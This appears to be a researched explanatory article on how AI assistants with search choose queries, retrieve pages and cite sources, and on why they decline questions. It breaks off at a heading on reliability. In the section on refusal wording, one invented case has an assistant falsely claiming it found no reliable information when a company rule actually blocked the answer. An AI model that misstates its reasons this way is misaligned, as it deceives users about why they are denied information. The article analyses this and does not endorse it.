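# How AI assistants with search choose and cite sources, and why they decline some questions

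## How an assistant with search produces a cited answer or declines

An AI assistant with search is a chatbot that looks up documents, usually web pages, before or while it writes a reply. It cites some of those pages for parts of the reply, and it declines to answer some questions. Researchers call this design a retrieval-augmented assistant. It runs on a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (its parameters) to improve its predictions. The model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

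During training, a model encodes a good deal of factual knowledge in its parameters, which is why it can name the capital of France without consulting any documents. This knowledge is called its parametric memory. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) listed three drawbacks: developers cannot easily extend or revise this memory, it offers little insight into where a prediction came from, and models sometimes produce "hallucinations", false statements that look plausible. Parametric memory also lacks anything published after the developers stopped collecting training text.

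Retrieval gives the model extra text when a user asks a question. That text can be newer than the training data, private, or too obscure for the model to have retained, and a reader can open the same page to check it. Storing and processing the text takes money and computing time, and *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method meant to reduce both by distilling retrieved information into an additional parametric memory.

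### From a question to a cited answer

In an example from its developer documentation, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a user ask when Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, was born. The example shows steps that users of the finished product may not see.

In most current products, the model first decides whether to search, in the limited sense that it generates either a search command or the start of an answer. Anthropic leaves this choice to the model. OpenAI offers developers one interface that always retrieves web pages before the model responds and another that lets the model choose. In the documented run, the model searched for Shannon's date of birth, even though the date is so widely published that the model could very probably have produced it from parametric memory.

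The next step is to write a search query. In the Shannon example, the model wrote "claude shannon birth date". A query doesn't have to resemble the question, and one question can lead to several queries. Microsoft offers three modes that differ mainly in how they handle queries. The fastest forwards the user's question to the search tool unchanged and bases the reply on the top-ranked sources. In the second, a reasoning model examines the results and may search again. The third, which Microsoft calls deep research, may open and read many pages over an extended investigation. Outsiders can often see the queries because the search record that developers receive usually includes them, but according to OpenAI's *Web search* guide, it does not always.

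The search engine then returns candidate pages, which are all the pages it returned for the question, whether or not the answer later cites them. In the Shannon example, the record includes the Wikipedia article on Shannon, with its address, title, date and content. Some systems, such as OpenAI's reasoning models, can then open a page and search within it. When Anthropic launched its search tool for developers, InfoQ (2025) reported that organisations could allow or block particular domains, so a page can be missing from the candidates even if it is relevant.

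A candidate page can affect the answer only if some of its text reaches the model's context window, the stretch of text from which the model predicts the next token. The window has limited space and also holds the user's question and any instructions from the company that runs the product, so systems select which text to include. With recent versions of Anthropic's search tool, available for Claude 4.6 and later models, the model can write and run code that filters the search results before they enter the window. A page removed by the filter has been retrieved but cannot affect the answer.

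The model now writes the answer, predicting each token from both its parameters and everything in the context window. This basic mechanism doesn't keep the two sources of information separate. In the Shannon run, the model wrote that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan.

Each citation is attached to a specific part of the text. In Anthropic's record, the sentence with the date has a citation, but the introductory words before it ("Based on the search results,") do not. OpenAI's version stores the cited page's address and title and the location of the citation. A reader who follows the Shannon link can confirm the date, but the link does not show that the model took the date from Wikipedia, because it could have come from parametric memory. Citation faithfulness is a separate property, which requires that the cited page both supports the claim and influenced the model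 in making it.

Finally, the product may check the reply before showing it, or block the exchange. Some of these checks are safety filters that run outside the model. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and in 2% of cases they received an error indicating that a safety filter had blocked the request, instead of a reply from the model. Other checks score the answer's quality and discard it if the score is too low. A birth date passes both kinds of check, and the user sees one sentence with one link.

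### Where the design came from

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from the 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research. They joined a language model with 400 million parameters to an index of Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage into a list of numbers, another did the same for the question, and the system fetched the passages whose numbers matched the question's most closely. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the fetched passages:

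p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The first factor measures how well a passage fits the question, and the second measures how likely the model is to write a given answer after reading that passage. An answer scores highly if well-matched passages make it likely. Training used only questions and correct answers, with no labels for the right passage. It adjusted the question network and the writing model together.

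On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, this system matched the reference answer exactly 44.5% of the time. The best model in the comparison that relied on parametric memory alone, with 11 billion parameters, reached 36.6%. The result more relevant to citations is that when none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time. Lewis and colleagues point out that some of these answers may have come from passages that held clues without the answer itself. But parametric memory probably accounts for part of the result, so even the earliest system of this kind did not simply copy from what it retrieved.

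In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 model to collect references for its answers. The model used a text-only browser with a short list of commands for searching Bing, following links, scrolling, finding phrases and quoting passages. After browsing, it wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotes. The training data consisted of about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. The references were largely meant to help the people comparing answers judge whether a source supported a claim without researching the subject themselves.

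People preferred the answers of the best version of WebGPT to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their method encourages the model to cherry-pick, because it rewards references that raters find convincing. They also removed all Reddit and Quora results from the search to keep the model from copying answers found there. Readers could not have told from WebGPT's references that these sites had been deliberately excluded.

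*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that sent the user's question to Google Search and returned a claim with a verbatim quotation beneath it. While the model was generating a quotation, the software allowed only text that appeared in the retrieved document, so the model could not invent one. Human raters judged 80% of the answers to a filtered set of 115 Natural Questions both plausible and supported by the quotation. The ratings measured only plausibility and support, and Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quotation showed why the model had generated the claim.

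### The grounds for declining

Both of these early systems could also decline to answer, but for different reasons. In GopherCite, a second model scored each draft answer, and the system returned "I don't know" if the score fell below a threshold. Its answers were good 80% of the time when it answered every question, and 90% of the time when it declined the lowest-scoring 30% or so. WebGPT had two commands that ended a session without an answer, one for "nonsense" questions and one for "controversial" ones.

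*Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), groups reasons for declining to answer by whether they lie in the question, the model's knowledge or human values. It uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, including a partial one.

- The question may be ambiguous or incomplete, or ask for something that nobody could know, such as the fastest form of transport in 2050. Wen and colleagues also place here the cases in which the accompanying documents are irrelevant, insufficient or in conflict. One of their examples asks how many stamps the USSR produced in 1938 and supplies a Wikipedia page on Soviet stamps that does not settle it.
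- The model may know too little. Asked for the occupation of a little-known person, it may have low confidence in any answer or a high chance of getting it wrong.
- An answer may compromise safety, privacy, fairness or other values. Requests for the model's personal opinions belong in this group as well.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) still uses the framework and illustrates it with pairs of near-identical requests. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous, and adding "2006" makes it clear. A model can name the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but should not name one for *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. For values, the paper contrasts a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

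Wen and colleagues also state the framework formally, using three scores between 0 and 1 for a question x and a draft answer y. The score a(x) measures how answerable the question is, c(x, y) measures the model's confidence, and h measures agreement with human values. A designer can apply h to the question alone or to the question and the draft together. The refusal function r(x, y) equals 1, a full refusal, if any score is 0, and equals 0, a full answer, if every score is 1. In all other cases, the designer chooses how to combine the scores, and the result is a partial answer. Someone studying these systems from outside can therefore infer from a full refusal that some score was 0, but not which one.

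Search makes the first two groups harder to separate. A question the model cannot answer from its parametric memory becomes easy once it retrieves the right page, and a fact it has stored can become doubtful when the retrieved pages disagree. For assistants with search, it is more useful to group these cases as evidential abstention, which means declining, or answering only in part, because the available evidence does not settle the question. Policy refusal, by contrast, means declining because a rule restricts the topic or the request, regardless of the evidence. Developers can instil such a rule through training, or the company that runs the product can add it afterwards.

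Other researchers make nearly the same distinction in different terms. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, separate "epistemic abstention" from "safety refusal" and note that the two look similar on the surface. von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, divide refusals into those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not. Their second group includes tasks that the developer's instructions prohibit, a category missing from Wen and colleagues' examples. Policy refusal has to cover these tasks too, since a company may keep its assistant off a subject for commercial reasons that have little to do with safety or ethics.

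### Why the wording does not settle the reason

In two invented cases, an assistant gives the same reply: "I couldn't find reliable information about that, so I can't give you an answer." In the first, someone asks how many people attended a village fair in 1931, and the assistant finds three pages about the village, none with an attendance figure. This is evidential abstention, and the stated reason is true. In the second, someone asks whether a candidate in next month's election ever paid a fine for tax evasion. The search returns a court record that answers the question, but the company behind the product has instructed the assistant to give no information about candidates. This is a policy refusal, so the stated reason is false. A stock phrase supplied by the company would be enough to produce the false reason, even if nobody intended to mislead.

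Real refusals often give the reader little explanation. In an August 2026 study by Li and colleagues of models including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, 23% of refusals gave no reason, 70% appealed to ethics or harm, 6% to the model's rules or guidelines, and 1% to a lack of ability or information. All the prompts asked for harmful content, so a trained or added rule presumably played a part in nearly every refusal, yet few replies mentioned one. The reasons given also varied by model. GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its own. The prompts were not search questions, and the proportions may well differ for those.

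Sometimes both grounds apply at once. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user asking for a graphic image from a model that cannot produce images and would have to refuse even if it could. They concluded that no intuitive set of refusal categories could be mutually exclusive, so they let a single refusal belong to several.

An assistant can also withhold an answer by deflecting, which means avoiding the question without openly declining it, for instance by changing the subject or answering an easier question. According to Menick and colleagues, some of the demonstrations used to train WebGPT did this. Studies differ on whether deflection counts as declining. Wen and colleagues classify ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions rather than as abstention. Li and colleagues judge a reply by whether it delivers what the user asked for, even if it contains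 no open refusal, and about 10% of the refusals they recorded were implicit. A study that searches only for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss most implicit refusals.

Vague answers raise the same problem. The forms of abstention that Wen and colleagues recognise include a reply that presents several perspectives without preferring one, and a cautious answer with a disclaimer. An assistant might give either because the pages it retrieved conflict, or because a rule requires it to stay neutral on the subject.

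An omission is relevant information or a relevant source that is missing from the answer, and it can be as small as one link. If the reply about Shannon had cited a genealogy site but not Wikipedia, the cause might have been that the search engine didn't return the Wikipedia article, a filter dropped it as redundant, or an administrator blocked the domain. The user would see the same single link in each case.

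## From question to candidate pages to citations

When ChatGPT's website displays a reply, the browser also receives data that the user does not see, including the search queries, the pages they returned and the references selected for the answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded this data from their own accounts from March to July 2026. Most earlier researchers had only the finished answers, so they could see which pages ChatGPT cited but not which ones it retrieved and left uncited.

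The 80 questions came from Search Arena, a public collection of real conversations with search assistants. Half were in Chinese and half in English, with equal numbers asking for a fact, a synthesis of information, an analysis or a recommendation. Jiang and colleagues put each question 20 times to GPT-5.3 Instant and 20 times to GPT-5.5 Instant, for 1,600 runs per version. They also tested GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a slower setting that reasons before it answers. OpenAI retired both before the collection was complete, so the data cover only 32 questions for GPT-5.2 Instant and 30 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some differences in the averages below may therefore come from the questions rather than the models.

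| ChatGPT setting | Search queries per run | Search rounds per run | Main candidate pages | Cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.36 | 1.18 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.06 | 1.06 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.82 | 3.20 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.45 | 1.04 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

A round is one use of the search tool, which can send several queries at once. GPT-5.4 Thinking retrieved about three times as many main candidates as GPT-5.5 Instant but cited only one or two more pages, so its links show a smaller part of the search. The last two columns do not give an exact citation rate because the candidate column leaves out supporting pages, which ChatGPT sometimes attaches to a reference. Jiang and colleagues counted these pages as cited whenever ChatGPT selected the reference, even if it did not display them separately, so users may see fewer than 6.5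 links.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, cited an even smaller share of the pages it consulted. Through OpenAI's developer interface, they sent it 651 questions about home internet service in the United States, 13 times each. On average it consulted 26 pages and cited 3. All 22,315 addresses it cited had appeared in its search results, so in this test the model never cited a page based only on what it had learned in training.

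Results from the developer interface do not reliably show which pages the consumer product cites. Jiang and colleagues also sent their 80 questions to GPT-5.5 through that interface, again 20 times each. The candidate pages from all those runs included only 22.5% of the addresses that ChatGPT's website had cited for the same questions.

### How the question becomes search queries

GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant never searched for the user's exact words in any run where Jiang and colleagues could see the queries. For Chinese questions, 67% of GPT-5.3 runs and 70% of GPT-5.5 runs used only English queries, while GPT-5.2 had searched in both languages 97% of the time. An English query can still return Chinese pages, but a person who asks in Chinese probably wouldn't expect the assistant to search only in English.

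Jiang and colleagues did not test whether this made the answers worse. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues gave six chatbots, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 2,100 multiple-choice questions in February 2026. The questions were drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details from the Hindi reports. A tilt towards English may have contributed to the lower accuracy, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because Arabic, Russian, Turkish and French showed no comparable drop.

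Rewriting also adds details the user never mentioned. In Chen and Koudas's test, GPT-5.4 nano split a question into about four keyword queries and kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user had not named to 28%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed closer to the question, adding a year to 2% and a brand to 5%.

To find out where the brands in the search queries came from, Chen and Koudas turned search off and asked each model which brands it would recommend for each question. GPT-5.4 nano included a brand in its queries 67% of the time if it had recommended that brand from memory, and 11% of the time if it had not. What a model learned in training therefore seems to influence its choice of sources before it has read any. The effect depends on the market. For small vendors of business software, about which the model had learned little, it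 added brands to only 3% of queries and got vendors' names from the first results.

GPT-5.4 Thinking narrowed its searches after the first round. The share of queries restricted to a particular website rose from 25% in the first round to 55% in later rounds, and the share containing an exact phrase in quotation marks rose from 1% to 23%. Only 13 of 4,077 later queries repeated an earlier one. The model searched more than once in 88% of runs where the task was to write a synthesis, but in only 11% of those where it was to find a fact. Jiang and colleagues caution that they did not establish whether the extra rounds found better pages.

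Some questions produce no search queries. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), written for Aiso Boost, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, reports that queries were observed for 18 of 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of 55 informational ones.

### Why the same question returns different pages

Over 20 runs of each question, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved an average of 132 different pages per question. Of these, 44.5% appeared in only one run, and fewer than 8% appeared in 14 or more. For GPT-5.3 Instant, 41% of pages appeared in only one run.

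Jiang and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs with the Jaccard similarity, the number of pages found in both runs divided by the number found in either. GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 0.29. At that similarity, two runs that each returned 23 pages would have about ten in common. Counting websites instead of exact pages raises the average to 0.40, because repeated searches often return different pages from the same site.

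Rewriting is one source of this instability. When Chen and Koudas ran the same question twice in one day, the two sets of queries had a Jaccard similarity of 2.7%, and the two sets of cited pages had a similarity of 15%.

The cited pages also change over longer periods. Chen and Koudas collected answers every day from June 24 to September 21, 2026, and compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website. The counts from one fortnight shared 40% of their variation with those from the next, but only 14% with those from ten weeks later. A page that ChatGPT cited heavily in July could have disappeared from its answers by September, even if nobody had edited it.

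A page's absence from a single answer is therefore weak evidence that a filter or rule excluded it. Repeating the question helps, but the model can change between runs. In two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions, ChatGPT switched without notice to a fallback model, after 14 runs in one and 16 in the other.

### What predicts a citation

Jiang and colleagues used the AUC (area under the curve) to test which features of a candidate page are associated with being cited by ChatGPT. For a score such as the length of the page's snippet, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cited page scores higher than a randomly chosen uncited candidate for the same question, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means the cited page always scores higher.

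The best simple predictor was recurrence, or how often a page turns up when someone asks the same question again. Jiang and colleagues set aside one run, counted each page's appearances in the other 19, and used the count to predict citations in the first. Keeping the runs separate mattered because a page that appears in more runs has more chances to be cited. The AUC was 0.65 for GPT-5.5 Instant and 0.62 for GPT-5.3 Instant. At 0.65, the count would still rank an uncited page above a cited one in about one pair out of three. The count was somewhat better at predicting which websites ChatGPT would cite, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.67.

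A snippet is the excerpt that the search returns with a page's address. Snippet length predicted citation with an AUC of 0.63 for GPT-5.5 and 0.61 for GPT-5.3. Most of the difference between cited and uncited snippets came from unusually long ones. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 17% of cited snippets had at least 500 characters, compared with 2% of uncited ones. The page's position in the search results had an AUC of 0.62 for GPT-5.5 but only 0.56 for GPT-5.3, and both versions cited about a fifth or more of the candidates beyond position 15. A recent publication date was not reliably associated with citation in either version.

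None of these figures shows what would happen if a publisher changed a page. A page's quality may explain both its recurrence and its citation, because a page that answers the question well may turn up under many queries and also be useful for writing the answer. Long snippets may also be more common for certain types of source or for pages near the top of the results.

Chen and Koudas show how such associations can mislead. Consultants often advise publishers to add a block of frequently asked questions to their pages. Across all websites, pages with such a block received 18% more citations. But when Chen and Koudas compared only pages on the same website, the advantage disappeared (the estimate was 3.4% fewer citations, not statistically distinguishable from zero). The blocks are more common on websites that assistants already cite heavily for other reasons. Pages whose title or best-matching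 paragraph closely resembled users' questions received more citations, even compared with other pages on the same website, but this too is an association.

To test whether the order of sources affects which ones get cited, Chen and Koudas took 100 questions, gave the models eight real sources for each with search turned off, and varied only the order. GPT-5.4 nano cited a source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's rate stayed between 57% and 59% at every position. Order therefore affected citations in at least one model, although this was a small model working from a fixed list. In live searches, GPT-5.4 nano's citation rate fell much more steeply, from 44% of the pages it ranked first to 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20, presumably partly because the lower-ranked pages were less relevant.

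Chen and Koudas found that retrieval explained citation counts far better than the page features they measured. How often a page appeared in the repeated searches and how often it made the top five explained 32% of the variation in citation counts between pages of the same website, while fourteen page features together explained 2.8%.

### What limits the candidates

A search engine can return only the pages stored in its index. ChatGPT appears to use several indexes. In *ChatGPT built its own search index*, Rudzki reports that from May 21 to July 21, 2026, a field in ChatGPT's data labeled the origin of each result with one of four names. Rudzki identifies one as OpenAI's own index and the other three as outside services that automatically copy search results. The article comes from Peec AI, which sells monitoring of AI search, and Rudzki infers part of this system from internal labels and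 job advertisements.

*ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025) relays further evidence of scraping, a report in The Information that OpenAI had partly relied on a company called SerpApi for Google results on news and sports. Google has sued SerpApi. A judge dismissed the original claims in July 2026 and Google filed an amended complaint, according to *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* (Southern, 2026). If Google wins, any assistant that depends on such a supplier could lose some of its candidate pages.

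Publishers can also keep their pages out, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that particular crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) should not visit. Compliance is voluntary. OpenAI says it runs separate crawlers for separate purposes. Blocking OAI-SearchBot keeps a site out of ChatGPT's search answers, except as a navigational link, while blocking GPTBot only signals that OpenAI should not train its models on the content. A third program, ChatGPT-User, opens pages in response to a user's request, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to it.

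Relatively few websites block the programs that fetch pages for answers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) puts the share at about 6% for each of Perplexity's crawler, ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's equivalent. News publishers are much more restrictive. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that about 75% of the publishers in its sample had blocked at least one OpenAI crawler at some point, though this figure includes blocks on crawlers that collect training data. Reputable news sites are also considerably more likely to restrict AI crawlers than misinformation sites, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). An assistant that obeyed every block could therefore have less reliable candidate pages.

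Paywalls have a limited effect on what an answer contains. In February 2026, Bridgman and Owen asked four inexpensive models with search, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, about 140 recent articles from Canadian news outlets (*AI News Audit*, 2026). The answers covered at least some of the article's distinctive reporting 64% of the time for paywalled outlets and 70% for free ones. Usually the model had found the same story on a free site, so the paywall mainly changed which outlet could be cited. In some cases, however, the records listed the paywalled address and the answer reproduced long passages word for word, which suggests that some retrieval tools can read pages closed to non-subscribers.

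### Whether blocking or licensing changes who is cited

The BBC tries to keep AI companies from using its content. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI products. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC. Perplexity used it for 36% of the queries, and Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above ordinary search results, used it for 52.5% of the 61 queries that produced an overview.

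The result for ChatGPT is expected if OpenAI respects the BBC's block. Perplexity's result is unexpected, because *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers too. In an earlier test described by Columbia Journalism Review, other chatbots also appeared to reach content from sites that had blocked them. A publisher's content can therefore appear in answers despite a block, but the citations alone do not show whether the assistant ignored robots.txt or got the text by another route.

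At the time of IPPR's test, a publisher could not leave AI Overviews without giving up some of its search traffic. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, compares the controls that Google offers:

| What the site does | Available | Leaves AI Overviews? | Cost in ordinary Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks Google's search crawler or forbids indexing | Always | Yes | Pages disappear or lose their description |
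| Forbids text snippets | Always | Yes | Listings lose their description and some clicks |
| Blocks Google-Extended, the control for AI training | Since September 2023 | No | None |
| Uses Google's AI opt-out setting | Worldwide since August 31, 2026 | Yes | None, according to Google |

Even before the new setting opened, sites that blocked Google-Extended were cited less often. When they ranked in the top ten results, AI Overviews cited them 40% of the time, compared with 47% for sites that blocked no AI crawler. The block cannot explain the gap, because Google-Extended does not control AI Overviews. The two groups of sites must differ in other ways, and such differences could also make a simple comparison of blockers with non-blockers misleading in another assistant.

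Liu then examined whether sites left AI Overviews once they could do so without a search penalty. Only a site's owner can see the opt-out setting, so Liu looked for sites that kept their search ranking but stopped appearing in AI Overviews. The one publicly confirmed user, the consulting firm Zyppy, fit this pattern. AI Overviews cited it on 6 of 10 results pages shortly before it opted out, and on none of 7 while it was opted out. Few other sites left. Of 14,871 sites that blocked AI crawlers, more than 99.5% were still receiving citations a week after the setting opened, and Liu found no sign of a wider departure by mid-November. A site that left would lose the clicks from its citations, and another site would probably take its place. Many publishers evidently refuse to supply training data but accept, or at least tolerate, being cited.

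There is less evidence on whether licensing deals affect citations. In IPPR's test, ChatGPT used the Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. But the Guardian was also Gemini's most common source, at 53%, so the OpenAI deal may have little to do with its prominence. *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports data in which OpenAI's own index treated licensed and unlicensed sites the same. Licensing could still matter where a publisher blocks other AI companies' crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* describes news outlets that blocked the popular AI crawlers except the one run by a company they had a deal with. To isolate the effect of a deal, researchers would need to compare an outlet's citations before and after signing with those of similar outlets that did not sign.

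## Which sources deployed assistants cite

Most people who audit commercial assistants, unlike Jiang and colleagues, can see only the finished answers. They ask a product a set of questions, collect the links in its answers and compare them with an outside reference, such as Google's results for the same questions or a list of reliability ratings.

### Overlap with ordinary search

Assistants usually cite a rather different set of websites from the ones Google returns for the same question. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto gave Google and four assistants 1,000 product-ranking queries, such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones", and compared the websites each assistant cited with those in Google's first ten results. The average Jaccard similarity was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for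 Perplexity Sonar Pro. For more than half of the queries, GPT-4o cited no website from Google's top ten. An assistant that cites few websites gets a low score even when Google also returns them all. For example, one that cited three sites, all in the top ten, would score only 30%.

In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran a broader mix of 4,706 queries on Google Search and five generative systems in September 2025. The queries included real Bing searches, questions people had put to chatbots, and topics then trending on Google. On average, 53% of the websites in Google's AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten search results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100.

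Drawing on a wider range of sources added little to the content. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to identify the main concepts relevant to each query. On average, the generative systems covered between 71% and 78% of these concepts, and the snippets of Google's first ten results covered 78%. One of the five systems, GPT-4o with search left optional, typically cited no pages. It correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching, but it described the boxer Ricky Hatton as alive when his death was a trending search.

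*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11,500 queries, using results collected on December 7 and 8, 2025. The first three rows below cover the 7,439 queries for which all three products returned sources. The last three show how similar each product's results were across two runs of a sample of 100 queries.

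| Comparison | Average Jaccard similarity of the pages |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and Google Search | 0.18 |
| Gemini and Google Search | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Google Search, two runs | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, two runs | 0.66 |
| Gemini, two runs | 0.46 |

Each product returned about nine pages per query, so a similarity of 0.18 means that AI Overviews and Google Search had roughly three in common. Variation between runs is too small to explain the difference. Grossman and colleagues also used a second measure, rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of each list. Google's ordinary results overlapped less with Bing's ordinary results (0.14) than with the pages returned by AI Overviews (0.23) or Gemini (0.21). The overlap figures alone therefore do not show that language models choose sources in an unusual way.

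AI Overviews were more sensitive than ordinary search to trivial changes in wording. Grossman and colleagues made edits such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. The rank-biased overlap between the sources before and after these edits was 0.49 for AI Overviews, compared with 0.69 when the same query was run twice. For Google Search, the figures were 0.74 and 0.86. The sources also changed over time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the Jaccard similarity between the old and new sets of pages was 18% for AI Overviews and 45% for ordinary results.

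Google's generative products also tend to cite less popular websites than Google Search does. Grossman and colleagues found that one of the 1,000 most popular websites came first for 52.7% of queries in Google Search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Over the full lists of sources, the shares of such websites were nearly equal in Google Search (37.8%) and AI Overviews (36.5%). Other companies' systems do not all share this tendency. Kirsten and colleagues found that GPT-4o with optional search cited fewer sites from the million most popular than Google did, but the ones it cited from that list were typically more popular, with a median rank of 1,124 against 2,352 for Google's results.

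Newer versions have since replaced most of the models in these tests. Search Engine Journal reported that Google upgraded AI Overviews to Gemini 3 in January 2026. It also reported a February 2026 estimate by the marketing firm BrightEdge of about 17% overlap between the pages cited in AI Overviews and Google's top ten. BrightEdge used different queries and methods from the earlier tests, so we can't tell from its estimate whether the upgrade changed anything.

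### A few favourites and many sites cited once

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) examined 366,087 citations from real conversations with 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models. The conversations took place between March and May 2025 and come from Search Arena, which also supplied Jiang and colleagues' questions. Yang's main findings concern the 32,865 citations (9%) that led to news outlets.

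The top twenty outlets received 67.3% of the news citations in answers from OpenAI's models, with Reuters at 22.8% and the Associated Press at 12.2%. The top twenty received 31.9% in answers from Google's models and 28.5% in answers from Perplexity's. Models from the same company cited very similar outlets, but the outlets differed widely between companies. Which news outlets users see cited therefore probably depends more on the company they choose than on which of its models they use.

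Yang also calculated the Gini index, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes:

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of citations to outlet i, U is the number of outlets, x̄ is the average number of citations per outlet, and the sum runs over all pairs of outlets. The index is 0 if every outlet receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a few receive nearly all of them. The index was 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google. Perplexity scored higher than Google, even though its top twenty outlets received a smaller share of its citations, because its models cited many outlets only once or twice. They cited 1,430 different outlets in total, against 881 for Google's. A high Gini index can therefore reflect many rarely cited outlets as well as heavy reliance on a few.

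Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found a similar pattern across websites of all kinds. They submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through the web interfaces of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of all citations. Of the 7,675 websites cited, 59.1% were cited just once, and together these supplied only about one citation in seven.

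Wikipedia came first in that test with 3.6% of citations, followed by PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, with 3.3%. News outlets barely appeared among the top 25 sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos report that government websites received a third of the citations to these 25, but they count PubMed Central as a government website. Its papers come from scientific journals, so the figure overstates how often the assistants relied on official statements.

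The type of source an assistant cites depends heavily on the question. For 300 queries about consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues sorted the sources into independent media, companies' own sites and social media. Independent media made up 65% of Claude's sources, 57% of GPT-4o's and 41% of Google's. Social media made up 34% of Google's, 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's. When the user wanted to buy something, companies' own sites were the largest group for every assistant, with 52% to 68% of the sources.

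The assistants also cited newer pages than Google returned. In a separate test on consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues found a median age of 62 days for Claude's sources, 80 for GPT-4o's, 90 for Perplexity's and 130 for Google's. These figures cover only pages with a recoverable date, which excludes more than a third of Google's pages and more than a third of Perplexity's.

Evidence on Chinese-language assistants comes mainly from *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for a Beijing company and study how to make content more visible in AI answers. They ran 614 queries three times each on the websites and mobile apps of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen, and collected 160,860 usable citation records. Most citations went to third-party content, and the assistants rarely linked directly to official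 sites. The website and app of the same assistant shared only about half of their cited domains, so an audit of one may describe the other poorly. OpenAI's developer interface was similarly a poor guide to ChatGPT's website.

### Reliability and political leaning

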